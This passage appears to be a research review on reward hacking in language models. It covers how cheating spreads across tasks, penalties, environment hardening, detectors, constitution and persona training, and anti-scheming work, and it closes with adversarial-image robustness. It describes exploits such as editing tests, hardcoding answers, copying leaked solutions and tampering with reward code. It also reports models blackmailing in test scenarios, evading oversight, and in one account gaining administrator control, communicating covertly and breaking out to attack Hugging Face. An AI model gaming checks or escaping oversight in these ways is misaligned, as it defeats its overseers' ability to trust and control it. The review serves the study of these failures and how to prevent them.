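Taylor and colleagues used demonstrations instead. Their dataset, *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), contains about a thousand tasks, most of them single-turn text tasks whose prompts include a flawed method for grading the answer. A thank-you note might earn points for each phrase like "grateful". Models that learned to stuff their answers with such phrases also cheated in other settings. They preferred graders who knew less, and when asked to write a reward function for themselves, they wrote one that gave high rewards.

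A later experiment used 8,993 generated tasks that varied in how much harm a hack required. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on about 750 tasks where cheating did only minor harm. On tasks where cheating meant doing serious harm and evading oversight, its rate of successful hacking rose from 28% to 78%. When the training tasks included no oversight, the rate still rose from 23% to 50%, so the model became more willing to evade oversight even though no training example involved doing so. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini barely changed in that second test.

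These results are weaker evidence about exploit types than about severity. One pipeline generated all the tasks, and every prompt explains how the reward works. A model could do well on the serious tasks by doing what it had practised on the minor ones, which is to read the scoring rule and list the commands that maximise the score.

### Hacking learned through reinforcement learning

Khalifa and colleagues showed how developers can accidentally fine-tune a model on demonstrations of cheating. They collected about 16,000 worked solutions to their number puzzle from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and kept the roughly 15,600 that passed the check. About 1.2% of these were hacks that o4-mini had produced unprompted. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had not learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone. After fine-tuning on this data, followed by the same reinforcement learning, it hacked on more than 96%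 of puzzles.

The hacking then spread to HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that hardcoded answers rose from 3% before any training to 38% afterwards for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 4% to 41% for its code-specialised version. For Qwen3-8B, the share rose from 3% after fine-tuning to 17% after reinforcement learning. On harder LeetCode problems, the final share was between 10% and 14% for all three models.

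Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models learned a disposition to exploit rewards rather than a specific technique, because overriding a test in the puzzle and hardcoding answers on HumanEval are different exploits. A loss of honest programming skill would also raise this rate, but it is very unlikely to explain the whole increase. If the number of hacks had stayed constant, honest passes would have had to fall by about 95% to raise the rate from 3% to 38%.

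Reinforcement learning on coding agents has produced more mixed results. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained GPT-OSS 20B in hackable multi-step coding environments. They then tested it on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. The hack rate rose from 3% to 38% on the half built from programming-contest problems, but only slightly on the half built from real software repositories. It also rose only slightly on the text tasks of *School of Reward Hacks*, where the model already cheated often. How far hacking spreads seems to depend a good deal on how closely the new task resembles the training tasks.

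### Preventing hacking or teaching restraint?

Khalifa and colleagues also tested whether the effect of a penalty carries over, but on only one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. An honest solution to the puzzle earned a reward of 1, and a hack earned $1 - p$, with $p$ set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Larger penalties also lowered the hack rate on the new problems, from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode.

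Both the tasks and the exploit changed in this test, as they had when hacking spread. The result at first looks like what a developer would hope for, since penalizing some exploits reduced the use of another that the penalty never covered.

But before training, the model hardcoded answers in only 3% of its passing HumanEval solutions. Training raised that to 38% without the penalty and 15% with it. So the penalty prevented about two thirds of the increase, but the penalised model still hardcoded answers five times as often as before training. A simpler explanation than restraint is that the penalised model learned less hacking, and so had less to carry over.

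A comparison with Ward and colleagues' GRAFT experiments on the same puzzle suggests the same conclusion. Their penalty covered only one of the puzzle's exploits, and the model kept hacking in another way during training. Its later use of hardcoded answers on LeetCode hardly fell. Carryover seems to depend on how much hacking of any kind the training rewarded. The comparison is loose because the two groups used different models and calculated their hack rates differently.

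A control run could help separate the two explanations. Researchers would train the same model on the puzzle with every loophole closed, so that it could neither learn to hack nor be penalised for hacking, and then test it on HumanEval. If this model hardcoded less often than the penalised one, the penalty would only have prevented some of the hardcoding that comes from learning to hack. If the penalised model hardcoded less often, it would have learned some restraint from the penalties that carried over to HumanEval.

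The alternative is to start with a model that already hacks on the held-out exploit and train it to stop hacking on others. Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues did this in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), the best-known early test of both kinds of carry-over. They trained a Claude model on a series of environments where it could cheat in increasingly serious ways, from telling users what they wanted to hear to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. In a final environment, used only for testing, the model could edit the code that calculated its own reward.

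After training on the full series of environments, the model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, compared with none in 100,000 for a model that had skipped the series. Retraining the hacking model not to game the early environments made reward tampering less common but did not eliminate it.

This is better evidence than the puzzle result that restraint spreads, because the model already had the tendency that the retraining reduced. The retraining targeted flattery and similar faults, but it also reduced a much more serious kind of exploit. However, the starting rate was only about 0.14%, and with so few cases, it is easier to show that some tampering survived than to measure how much the retraining removed. Denison and colleagues also found that mixing ordinary harmlessness training into the gameable environments did not prevent reward tampering.

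### Honest examples work better than missing bad ones

If a penalty mostly limits what a model learns about hacking, removing hacking examples from its training data might have the same effect. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B on several versions of a dataset that combined 605 examples from *School of Reward Hacks* with an equal number of harmless ones. One version left out 151 of the hacking examples. Two others replaced those 151 with honest answers, either to the same tasks or to different ones. A language model then scored each fine-tuned model's answers to 150 new tasks for hacking, from 0 to 100.

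| Training data | Average hacking score | Answers scoring 50 or more |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 20.9 | 12% |
| All 605 hacking examples | 63.5 | 71% |
| 151 hacking examples deleted | about 63 | 71% |
| 151 replaced by honest answers to the same tasks | about 42 | 39% |
| 151 replaced by honest answers to other tasks | about 41 | 36% |

Deleting a quarter of the hacking examples had almost no effect, because the remaining 454 were enough to teach the model to hack. Replacing them with honest answers lowered the score by 21 points relative to deletion. This effect fell just short of the 21.3-point threshold Epifano had set in advance, and the interval around it is wide, from 8 to 34 points. Honest answers to other tasks worked about as well as honest answers to the same tasks, which suggests that the model learned more from them than the correct responses to particular prompts.

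What the model learned may still be narrow. The dataset's prompts follow templates within 34 classes of task, and it contains 537 pairs of near-duplicates. Epifano therefore labels the result "within-distribution mitigation", a limit that few papers on countermeasures state so plainly. The 150 test tasks were new, but they came from the same classes as the training tasks, and the honest answers had shown the model how to behave on tasks of that sort. Holding out whole classes, along with their flawed scoring rules, would turn the same experiment into a test on unfamiliar exploits.

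Training on written rules has also reduced hacking on some tests but not others. Before the reinforcement learning described above, Khursheed and colleagues trained copies of GPT-OSS 20B on constitutions, documents that set out how a model should behave. One of the five rules told the model never to game an evaluation. The training reduced hacking on *School of Reward Hacks*, but on ImpossibleBench's software repositories the trained models hacked about as often as the original. The rule applies equally to both tests, since both involve gaming an evaluation. The results probably differed because the constitution training used questions and answers, which are much more similar to single-turn text tasks than to many steps of work on a codebase.

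Reinforcement learning that rewarded hacks then taught the constitution-trained models to hack on ImpossibleBench anyway. On *School of Reward Hacks*, where constitution training had already reduced hacking, they still hacked less than the original model did after the same reinforcement learning.

### When a detector generalizes instead of the model

Of these groups, only Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, measured the spread of hacking, detection and mitigation across the same set of exploits. They studied three kinds of hack: abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees (sycophancy), padding answers (length bias), and hardcoding outputs and manipulating tests (code gaming). Their reward comes from a learned model of human preferences, which can wrongly give all three hacks high scores.

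Their method has two stages:

1. One model, the Hacker, learns to earn high reward by exploiting the reward model. A small network, the Auditor, reads the reward model's internal activity and learns to tell exploits from genuine answers. The Hacker also earns more for getting past the Auditor, so the two improve against each other.
2. The developers freeze the Auditor and use it while training the model they actually want. It estimates the probability $A$ that an answer is genuine, and training uses the reduced reward

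$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \cdot A^{\gamma}$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score and $\gamma$ sets how harshly to treat suspicious answers. With $\gamma = 2$, an answer that the Auditor rates at 0.9 keeps 81% of its reward, and an answer rated at 0.2 keeps 4%.

Hacking spread in both directions between code and conversation. A Hacker trained only on code gaming became more sycophantic (36.2% to 58.7%), and one trained only on sycophancy gamed code more often (4.2% to 28.3%).

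Detection transferred less evenly. Beigi and colleagues measured it by the chance that the Auditor rates a random genuine answer above a random exploit, which is 0.5 for pure guessing. Auditors transferred between sycophancy and length bias scored 0.75 to 0.77, but those transferred to or from code gaming scored only 0.55 to 0.62. A Hacker trained on sycophancy gamed code much more often, yet an Auditor trained on sycophancy could barely tell code gaming from genuine answers.

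The mitigation results follow the same pattern.

| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy | Answer length (tokens) | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Auditor | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Length bias | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Code gaming | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |
| All three | 39.2% | 165 | 21.4% |

Sycophancy and length bias are nearly interchangeable as training for the Auditor. An Auditor trained on one achieves about 90% as much improvement on the other as an Auditor trained on that other hack directly. An Auditor trained on code gaming achieves a little over half of the possible improvement on these two conversational hacks, but Auditors trained on the conversational hacks achieve only 23% to 31% of the possible reduction in code gaming.

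Even that smaller figure may be an overestimate of the Auditor's contribution. In their main experiments, Beigi and colleagues also tried penalising drift from the model's original behaviour without using a detector. This cut code gaming from 60.8% to 47.9% for Llama-2-7B, whose starting rates match those in the transfer test. Using the sycophancy-trained Auditor, along with a drift penalty, cut code gaming to 48.2%. Training the detector on sycophancy may therefore have added nothing on code. The same comparison is more favourable for transfer between the two conversational hacks, where the drift penalty alone left sycophancy at 57.6% and answer length at 271 tokens.

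The Auditor also appears to stay in place during training on the new kind of hack, which further limits these results. If so, a low hack rate means that the Auditor detected enough of the new hacks to remove the incentive for them, not that a model learned restraint on one kind of hack and applied it to another.

### Why does spreading hacking not imply spreading restraint?

In 2024 experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, restraint generally did not spread to other datasets as hacking did. The researchers trained the model either on answers that hacked or on honest, helpful answers to the same kinds of prompt. In most settings, even the honest answers raised hacking on the other datasets compared with no training, though by less than the hacking answers did. The researchers suggested that fine-tuning on almost any data can weaken a model's existing safeguards, or that the training helped the model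 understand the questions better.

That is an old model, and Epifano's honest answers did reduce hacking within their own distribution. But there are also theoretical reasons to expect a difference.

Penalising one exploit does not determine how broad a rule the model learns. If training penalises edits to the tests, a model could learn either "do the task as intended" or "do not edit the tests". Both rules avoid every penalty, so the penalty does not favour the broader one, and the narrower one earns more reward if some other exploit is open and unmonitored. Hacking demonstrations across 13 exploit types are less ambiguous, because one habit, looking for whatever the checker will accept, helps with all of them. Penalising many different exploit types should reduce the ambiguity of penalties, since a long list of prohibitions becomes harder to learn than a general rule, but this is a conjecture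 for experiments to test.

Restraint also has to meet a higher standard than hacking, because hacking causes trouble even if it carries over to only some new exploits, while restraint has to hold for nearly all of them. GPT-OSS 20B exploited about a quarter of the held-out problems in djinn without being asked to, which is convincing evidence that hacking had spread. If a model still hacked on a quarter of held-out problems after a countermeasure, few people would say that restraint had spread successfully. As an invented example, suppose that a task offers ten exploits and a model leaves each one alone 95% of the time. If those choices are independent, the model uses none of them with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, and hacks in the other 40% of attempts.

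A model can also learn restraint without losing the ability to hack. After fine-tuning, Qwen 3 32B rarely exploited the held-out problems unasked, but it found as many exploits as GPT-OSS when the prompt asked for them. A penalty discourages hacking in the situations where the model received it, but this effect may not carry over to new situations, where the model can still hack.

The best argument that restraint carries over as hacking does is that one internal tendency might drive many kinds of hack, so suppressing that tendency through one kind would suppress the others too. Some evidence supports a shared tendency. For example, hardcoding fell when Ward and colleagues deleted GRAFT's forget adapter, even though the puzzle they trained on offered no way to hardcode answers. But deleting the adapter removed the parameters that had absorbed the hacking, whereas an ordinary penalty lets training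 make whatever change most easily avoids the penalty. That change may affect only the last action in a hack, not the tendency behind it.

djinn would allow a more sensitive version of Denison and colleagues' retraining test. GPT-OSS 20B, once fine-tuned on 13 exploit types, hacks often enough on the other 13 for a reduction to be visible. Researchers could retrain that model not to hack on the first 13 and measure the others again, next to a copy that received the same amount of ordinary coding practice without any exploits. None of the experiments described here included that comparison. Without the second copy, a fall in hacking might only mean that further training of any kind had worn the habit away.

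## Do general dispositions hold up better than exploit-specific patches?

A developer who finds a model editing its tests can patch that one exploit, for instance by making the test files read-only or penalising edits. The developer can instead train a general disposition to do tasks as intended, which could also prevent exploits that nobody has found yet.

Patches usually take little work, and a developer can check one by trying the exploit again. A patch made in the environment also removes the reward for the exploit, so reinforcement learning no longer strengthens it. This could also reduce hacking on new tasks, because how much a model hacks there seems to depend on how much hacking its training rewarded. But developers can't patch an exploit until someone notices it.

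Training a general disposition against reward hacking does not require a list of exploits. But a disposition is much harder to check than a patch, and there is little evidence that a model that learns to avoid one exploit will also avoid others.

### How good does a disposition have to be?

Suppose an untreated model hacks in a share $h$ of attempts, and a fraction $q$ of those hacks use exploits that the patches cover. The patches stop all of these, but in a fraction $s$ of the blocked cases the model switches to another exploit. A disposition instead prevents a fraction $r$ of all hacks, whatever their type. The hack rates are then

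$$H_{\text{patches}} = h(1 - q + sq) \qquad H_{\text{disposition}} = h(1 - r)$$

and patches do better when $q(1 - s) > r$. In the earlier invented example, test editing made up 80% of hacks, and the model switched in 45% of the blocked cases. A disposition would have had to prevent more than 44% of all hacks to beat that penalty.

If the evaluation counts only held-out exploit types, $q$ is zero by definition. Patches can then help only indirectly, by giving the model less practice at hacking, and they can do harm if the model switches to other exploits.

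### Hardening the environment

Thaman measured how well patches work when the developer knows where the weaknesses are. The 13 models tested worked as agents on multi-step tasks such as cleaning data and analysing logs. In the standard version, the grading scripts and some metadata are in the same workspace as the task files, much as in SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of real software repairs. The hardened version randomises intermediate outputs, verifies each step, protects the files that affect the grade, and limits what the agent can read.

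Hardening cut exploit use from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, while task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Protecting the grading files and strictly parsing outputs, without other fixes, removed about 42% of exploit use. Limiting file access alone removed about 37%, so the full reduction needed several fixes together.

In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain records from a large log. It found a metadata file that already contained the answer and copied it, which took two commands instead of about eight. When Thaman removed the metadata folder, o3 solved the task honestly. In this case at least, closing the loophole did not lead to another exploit.

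Thaman changed the environments and didn't train any models, so the 0.8% measures how exploitable the hardened tasks are, not what the same models would do with a loophole elsewhere. The rules that classified the runs might also miss new strategies, and Thaman expects diminishing returns from hardening as models find subtler exploits.

Another result from the same benchmark counts against relying on dispositions alone. Thaman made harder variants of the tasks, which left the same exploits open but raised the median length of an honest solution from 12 tool calls to 23. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. The second increase is too small to be significant by itself, but the pattern across models is clear. Closing a loophole blocks that exploit however hard the task is, but a model that shows no exploits on ordinary tasks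 may start using them when honest solutions take more work.

### Searching for loopholes before training

Thaman's hardening covered one benchmark. *MiMo-V2.6* illustrates the work of patching environments for a large training run. Its developers at Xiaomi found that models repairing software often looked up the published fix instead of working it out. Before training, Xiaomi deleted build logs, leftover patches and later version history, and cut the environments off from the network.

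Their hacking agent, which started from examples of the known leaks, then found many routes the cleanup had missed. It kept finding more after each round of repairs until it found none.

That stopping point depends on how good the hacking agent is. A model that improves during training may find exploits the agent missed, so the developers kept auditing attempts throughout. They set an attempt's reward to zero whenever a grader confirmed that the attempt relied on a leaked or external answer. The confirmed share stayed below 2% for both models they trained. Each training step had about 25,000 attempts, so even 1% would be 250 hacks a step. The grader checked only for leaked and external answers, so the figure may not include other exploit types.

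Other undesirable shortcuts did appear in a separate comparison, where the developers trained models on coding tasks with and without a quality grader. The grader ranked the passing attempts at each problem and gave more credit to solutions that did what the task required and little else. Models trained without it increasingly suppressed errors, loosened validation and changed settings specifically for the evaluation, while those trained with it tended to write smaller, more precise fixes. This approach is broader than a patch because it rewards good work without targeting a specific exploit, but it still acts only on what the grader detects.

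The developers also tried to change the model's tendencies directly. They took cases of hacking from early experiments and had the model reflect on its faulty reasoning, revise that step and continue as the task specified. They added these examples to mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning. They found that the data improved alignment but give no figure for its effect, so it is unclear how much of the low hack rate came from the data rather than the cleanup. Every example started from a hack they had already seen, so the model may have learned to catch itself cheating in general, or only to avoid looking up fixes.

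### What happens when a patch comes late?

Alibaba's Qwen team dealt with a similar leak in its coding model Qwen3-Coder-Next. According to Rogero, the team blocked certain actions involving GitHub, and the agents tried to get around the block with other commands. Blocking a command removes one way to reach the answer but may leave others open. MiMo's network isolation is a broader patch because it closes every route that needs a connection.

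Rogero also describes a much more serious case at OpenAI in 2026. For over two months, models in training exploited an internal software management system, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI learned of this only when the system crashed in early July. The company revoked the access, patched the vulnerabilities and continued training. Within days the models had found a new way to communicate through the same system, and shortly afterwards they broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets.

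The timing of the patches may explain much of the difference from MiMo. Xiaomi closed most of its loopholes before the main training run, so successful hacking earned relatively little reward during that run. OpenAI's patches came after two months of training had rewarded models that were exploiting the system. A late patch closes the loophole but leaves any tendency to exploit that the model has already learned. Neither case included a control, and the models and environments differed in many other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation.

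### Training close to the test and far from it

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) offers the most direct comparison of narrow and broad training. It tested ethical dilemmas rather than reward hacks, so there was no automatic check to fool. In each fictional scenario, a Claude model working as an agent has a goal and an unethical way to pursue it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The experiment is still relevant because it compared training that closely resembled the test with training that did not, and included a separate audit afterwards.

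Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases, averaged over the three kinds of scenario. The researchers fine-tuned it on several datasets.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, good behaviour only | about 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with ethical reasoning added | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More near-copies with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
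| "Difficult advice" | 3 million | about 1% |

The first dataset of near-copies contained about 10,000 transcripts. Claude generated scenarios very similar to the test, and the researchers kept only the responses in which the model did not misbehave. But training on these transcripts reduced misbehaviour only to 15%.

They then gave the model extra instructions while it generated the training data, for example to be transparent and to respect established rules even when it disagreed with them. They removed these instructions before training. The responses now tended to explain why the model wouldn't take the unethical option, and training on them reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. Nearly tripling the data reduced it to about 1%.

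In the "difficult advice" data, a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and asks Claude what to do. Claude has nothing at stake and no tools to use. Training on three million tokens of these conversations matched the result of training on 85 million tokens of near-copies.

The separate audit covered a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on near-copies did not reduce misbehaviour there, and the model trained on difficult advice had the best overall score. Anthropic saw something similar in its released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on near-copies, had a blackmail rate close to zero. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first released model trained with the broader methods. On the blackmail test alone, the problem would have looked solved in both models.

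### Was it the distance or the answers?

The advice data differed from the near-copies in how it was made as well as in its subject. Claude drafted and improved each user's question, wrote an answer, and then rewrote the answer using the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the final rewrite, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no additional training. Leaving out the improvement of the questions raised misbehaviour only to 2%.

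So moving the training data away from the test helped very little by itself. Answer quality accounted for most of the difference, as it had with the near-copies. The near-copies' answers came from a simpler process, and rewriting them the same way would show whether distance from the test helps at all by itself. The audit suggests that it does, but the difference in answer quality affects that comparison too.

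Other training that never mentioned the test scenarios also helped. In one experiment, training on a large set of documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Adding tool definitions and more varied system prompts to ordinary harmlessness training made models improve slightly faster, even though the tools were useless for the tasks. These improvements lasted through further reinforcement learning.

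Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed in up to 96% of cases. These results can't separate the effects of the two approaches, because Haiku 4.5 was one of the two released models that Anthropic trained on near-copies.

The results are also hard to extend to reward hacking. The later reinforcement learning used harmlessness environments that rewarded roughly what the earlier training had taught, whereas a hackable coding environment rewards the opposite. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe that their methods would make a model less likely to learn reward hacking in environments that encourage it. The experiments with GPT-OSS 20B support this view, since the model learned to hack despite its constitution training.

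Thaman's benchmark includes both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Neither used an exploit on the standard tasks, and on the hard variants their exploit rates were 1.8% and 1.2%, a difference well within the noise. The broader training that made these models differ in ethical misbehaviour had no visible effect on reward hacking. But the models differ in many other ways, and with rates this low the benchmark could not have shown much of a difference.

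### Training against covert actions

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, tried another general method in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They taught OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about a written specification that forbids covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They then tested both models on 26 evaluations, covering more than 180 environments, that differed substantially from the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

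This held-out test is much wider than those in most studies of reward hacking, and the reduction is large. Some of the reduction may come from the models' awareness that they were being tested. The models often mentioned this possibility in their reasoning, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less common.

Covert actions also overlap only partly with reward hacks. A model that copies an answer file and reports doing so has hacked the task, but not covertly. Training against concealment could therefore make hacks easier to notice without making them much rarer.

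Rogero also describes a later study by OpenAI and Apollo of what o3 did when human instructions conflicted with a grader's preferences. As training progressed, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over the instructions. If that is typical, a disposition to do tasks as intended has to persist through reinforcement learning that works against it.

### General requests and specific warnings

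Prompts are an easy way to compare general and specific instructions, although they do not change the model. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) planted a folder containing the reference solution and the tests in each of 89 terminal and coding tasks. Software recorded any access to those files, so nobody had to judge afterwards whether an attempt was a hack. Five models attempted every task under five sets of instructions. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

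| Added instruction | Hack rate |
|---|---|
| None | 34.5% |
| Avoid any vulnerability that allows an unintended solution | 15.9% |
| Avoid exploiting any information leak | 5.7% |
| Do not access files with solutions or tests | 0% |
| Do not read the contents of the planted folder | 0% |

The general request halved the hack rate, and the specific instructions eliminated the recorded hacks. For GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the general request reduced hacking from 44.9% to 25.0%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, hacking more with the general request (59.8%) than with no instruction (47.7%). It still opened the folder in 16.3% of attempts when the prompt specifically forbade it.

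General requests were even less useful in an older test by METR, an independent evaluator. In the 2025 results that Rogero reproduces, the model hacked in 80% of attempts both with the original prompt and with a request not to cheat. The rate rose to 95% with a request to use methods that the task's designer had probably intended.

Roth and colleagues consider the general request the most realistic condition, because a developer can't name a vulnerability that nobody has discovered. Their comparison also favours the specific warnings, since every warning names or describes the exploit that the test measures. An agent that avoided the folder but cheated in some other way would count as honest. Planting a second exploit that the warning doesn't mention would make the comparison fairer.

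The models' written reasoning shows that a general instruction can fail because the model has to decide what counts as cheating, and a specific one can fail because it omits whatever its author didn't think of. Given the general request, Gemini considered whether running the reference solution was an exploit or the intended method, and chose the convenient answer, that it was intended. Claude Opus 5 was warned about an information leak, but it consulted the reference solution for its method and treated only the answer as off limits. GLM-5.2 was told not to read the contents of the folder, but it noted that it had already run the files and that the instruction did not forbid running them.

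The benchmark also gives a reason to doubt that a single disposition governs all reward hacking. Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on ImpossibleBench, and GLM-5.2 hacked least often of the four there but most often on the planted folders. If one general tendency drove both kinds of hacking, the rankings should roughly agree. Four models are too few to settle this, and all of them hacked at least 78% of the impossible tasks, which leaves little room to rank them. Still, reducing one kind of hacking may not reduce the others.

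### Preserving the model's default behaviour

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training method that needs neither a list of exploits nor a monitor. The method assumes that a language model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it acts as when no system prompt assigns another, and that this persona also influences its behaviour under other prompts. If training changes the default persona, the change spreads widely.

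Their method therefore trains the model under one system prompt while penalising changes in how it behaves with no system prompt. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(s_{\text{train}}) + w\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(f_\theta(\cdot \mid s_{\text{default}})\,\|\,f_0(\cdot \mid s_{\text{default}})\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss under the training prompt, $f_0$ is the original model, $f_\theta$ is the model in training, and $w$ is a weight, here 0.05. The term $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new model's responses have moved from the original's when neither has a system prompt. An exploit that the original model would almost never have produced is expensive under this penalty, whatever its type.

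Zhao and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-4B in the coding environment from *Steering RL Training*, which has a replaceable test function. They trained the model with a system prompt describing a programmer and tested it with four prompts, two of which appear here.

| Training method | Problems solved, programmer prompt | Hack rate, programmer prompt | Hack rate, prompt forbidding hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
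| No training | 38.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 45.4% | 49.8% | 53.6% |
| With a penalty on all drift | 40.7% | 0% | 0% |
| With inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 42.7% | 39.1% |
| With the persona regularizer | 44.2% | 0.2% | 0% |

Across all four test prompts, the regularizer cut hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% and kept most of the gain in honest performance. A penalty on drift under the training prompt also stopped the hacking, but the model learned less. Accuracy varies by several points between training runs, so the regularizer's advantage in accuracy is less certain than its effect on hacking. Inoculation prompting had reduced hacking considerably in the number puzzle but had little effect in this environment.

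Hacking rates stayed low under new prompts. This is a meaningful improvement, because reinforcement learning alone had made the model hack even when the prompt forbade it. But every test used the same exploit, and a different one might have produced a different result.

It is also unclear whether the method would work on other exploits. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the regularizer makes the exploit rarer during training, so reinforcement learning has fewer chances to reward it. If so, the model may have only avoided learning one hack, rather than learned restraint. When they taught Qwen3-4B to hack from demonstrations, the regularizer largely confined the hacking to the training prompt but did not remove it. The regularized model still hacked in 74% of attempts under that prompt, compared with an average of 11% under other prompts.

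These questions would take fairly little work to investigate, since the trained models already exist. Researchers could give them coding tasks that allow other exploits, such as hardcoding the answers to visible test cases. They could also continue reinforcement learning with a second loophole open and see whether the regularizer suppresses it too. There is some reason to expect that it would, because the penalty isn't specific to any one exploit.

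### How far does alignment training reach?

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) is much less optimistic about general training than *Teaching Claude Why*. Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. By then, Claude models had been scoring perfectly on the blackmail test for about a year.

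*Teaching Claude Why* reports several findings that support this view. Anthropic's earlier alignment training was mostly chat, and it was no longer enough once models began to act with tools. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, possibly because some of its good behaviour was tied to the Claude character. Even after training on documents about the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe.

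The two assessments are compatible, because alignment training can often generalize poorly while some datasets, such as the rewritten advice, generalize much better than others. But nobody can yet predict which datasets will generalize well. Kutasov and colleagues tried many variants and found that the details of the answers greatly affected the results, and they don't fully understand why their best methods work. A developer who adopts a general method therefore has to test it on the behaviour they care about. For reward hacking, that means testing on exploits the training did not cover.

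### The comparison nobody has run

No published experiment seems to have compared patches and dispositions on the same held-out exploit types. EleutherAI's testbed would be a natural place to do it. With its exploit types split into a trained half and a held-out half, researchers could train five copies of one model:

1. The first copy trains with the trained half open and no countermeasure.
2. A second trains in the same environments after the researchers have closed those exploits.
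3. A third trains with the exploits open and a penalty on each of them.
4. A fourth receives general training, such as advice data or a constitution, and then trains with the exploits open and no penalty.
5. The last receives the general training and then trains in the environments with the exploits closed.

The copies without general training would receive an equal amount of ordinary data instead. The researchers would then test every copy on both halves with the loopholes open and report hack rates on each half, along with honest performance. They would repeat the procedure with several splits.

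The second copy may be hard to beat. Its training never rewarded a hack, so it may use held-out exploits no more often than the original model did. If the fifth copy hacks no less often than the second, the general training has had no benefit beyond that of a clean environment. The fourth copy shows whether a disposition survives when the environment rewards hacking, which is closer to the situation of a developer who has not found every loophole. The comparison also requires an original model that hacks fairly often on the held-out types, because otherwise the second and fifth copies would both score near zero.

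## What did research on unforeseen adversarial attacks find?

By 2019, computer vision researchers were comparing narrow and broad defences on held-out threats, which in their case were attacks on image classifiers rather than exploits. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. For example, a photo of a dog may look the same to a person after every pixel has shifted a little, but a classifier may label it a truck. The attacker usually has access to the model's internals and uses them to work out which small changes are most likely to cause an error.

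Adversarial training adds such examples to training with their correct labels:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label, $\delta_i$ the attacker's change, $\varepsilon$ the largest change allowed, and $\mathcal{L}$ the error of the model $f_\theta$. The attacker looks for the most damaging change within the limit, and training then adjusts the model to classify the changed image correctly.

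Attack types differ partly in how the researcher measures the size of a change. An $L_\infty$ limit caps the change to any single pixel value, an $L_1$ limit caps the total size of all the changes, and an $L_2$ limit caps the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. Other attacks warp the image, shift its colours or cover it with artificial snow. Adversarial training only covers the changes that the attack used in training can search.

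### Training on one attack and testing on another

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) trained each classifier against a single attack, using photos from 100 categories, and tested it against five. The JPEG attack alters the compressed form of the image. The last column counts an image only if the classifier withstood all five attacks on it.

| Trained against | No attack | $L_\infty$ | $L_2$ | JPEG | Warping | Recolouring | All five |
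|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| $L_\infty$ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| $L_2$ | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| JPEG | 84.8% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 74.8% | 0.3% | 21.0% | 0.1% |
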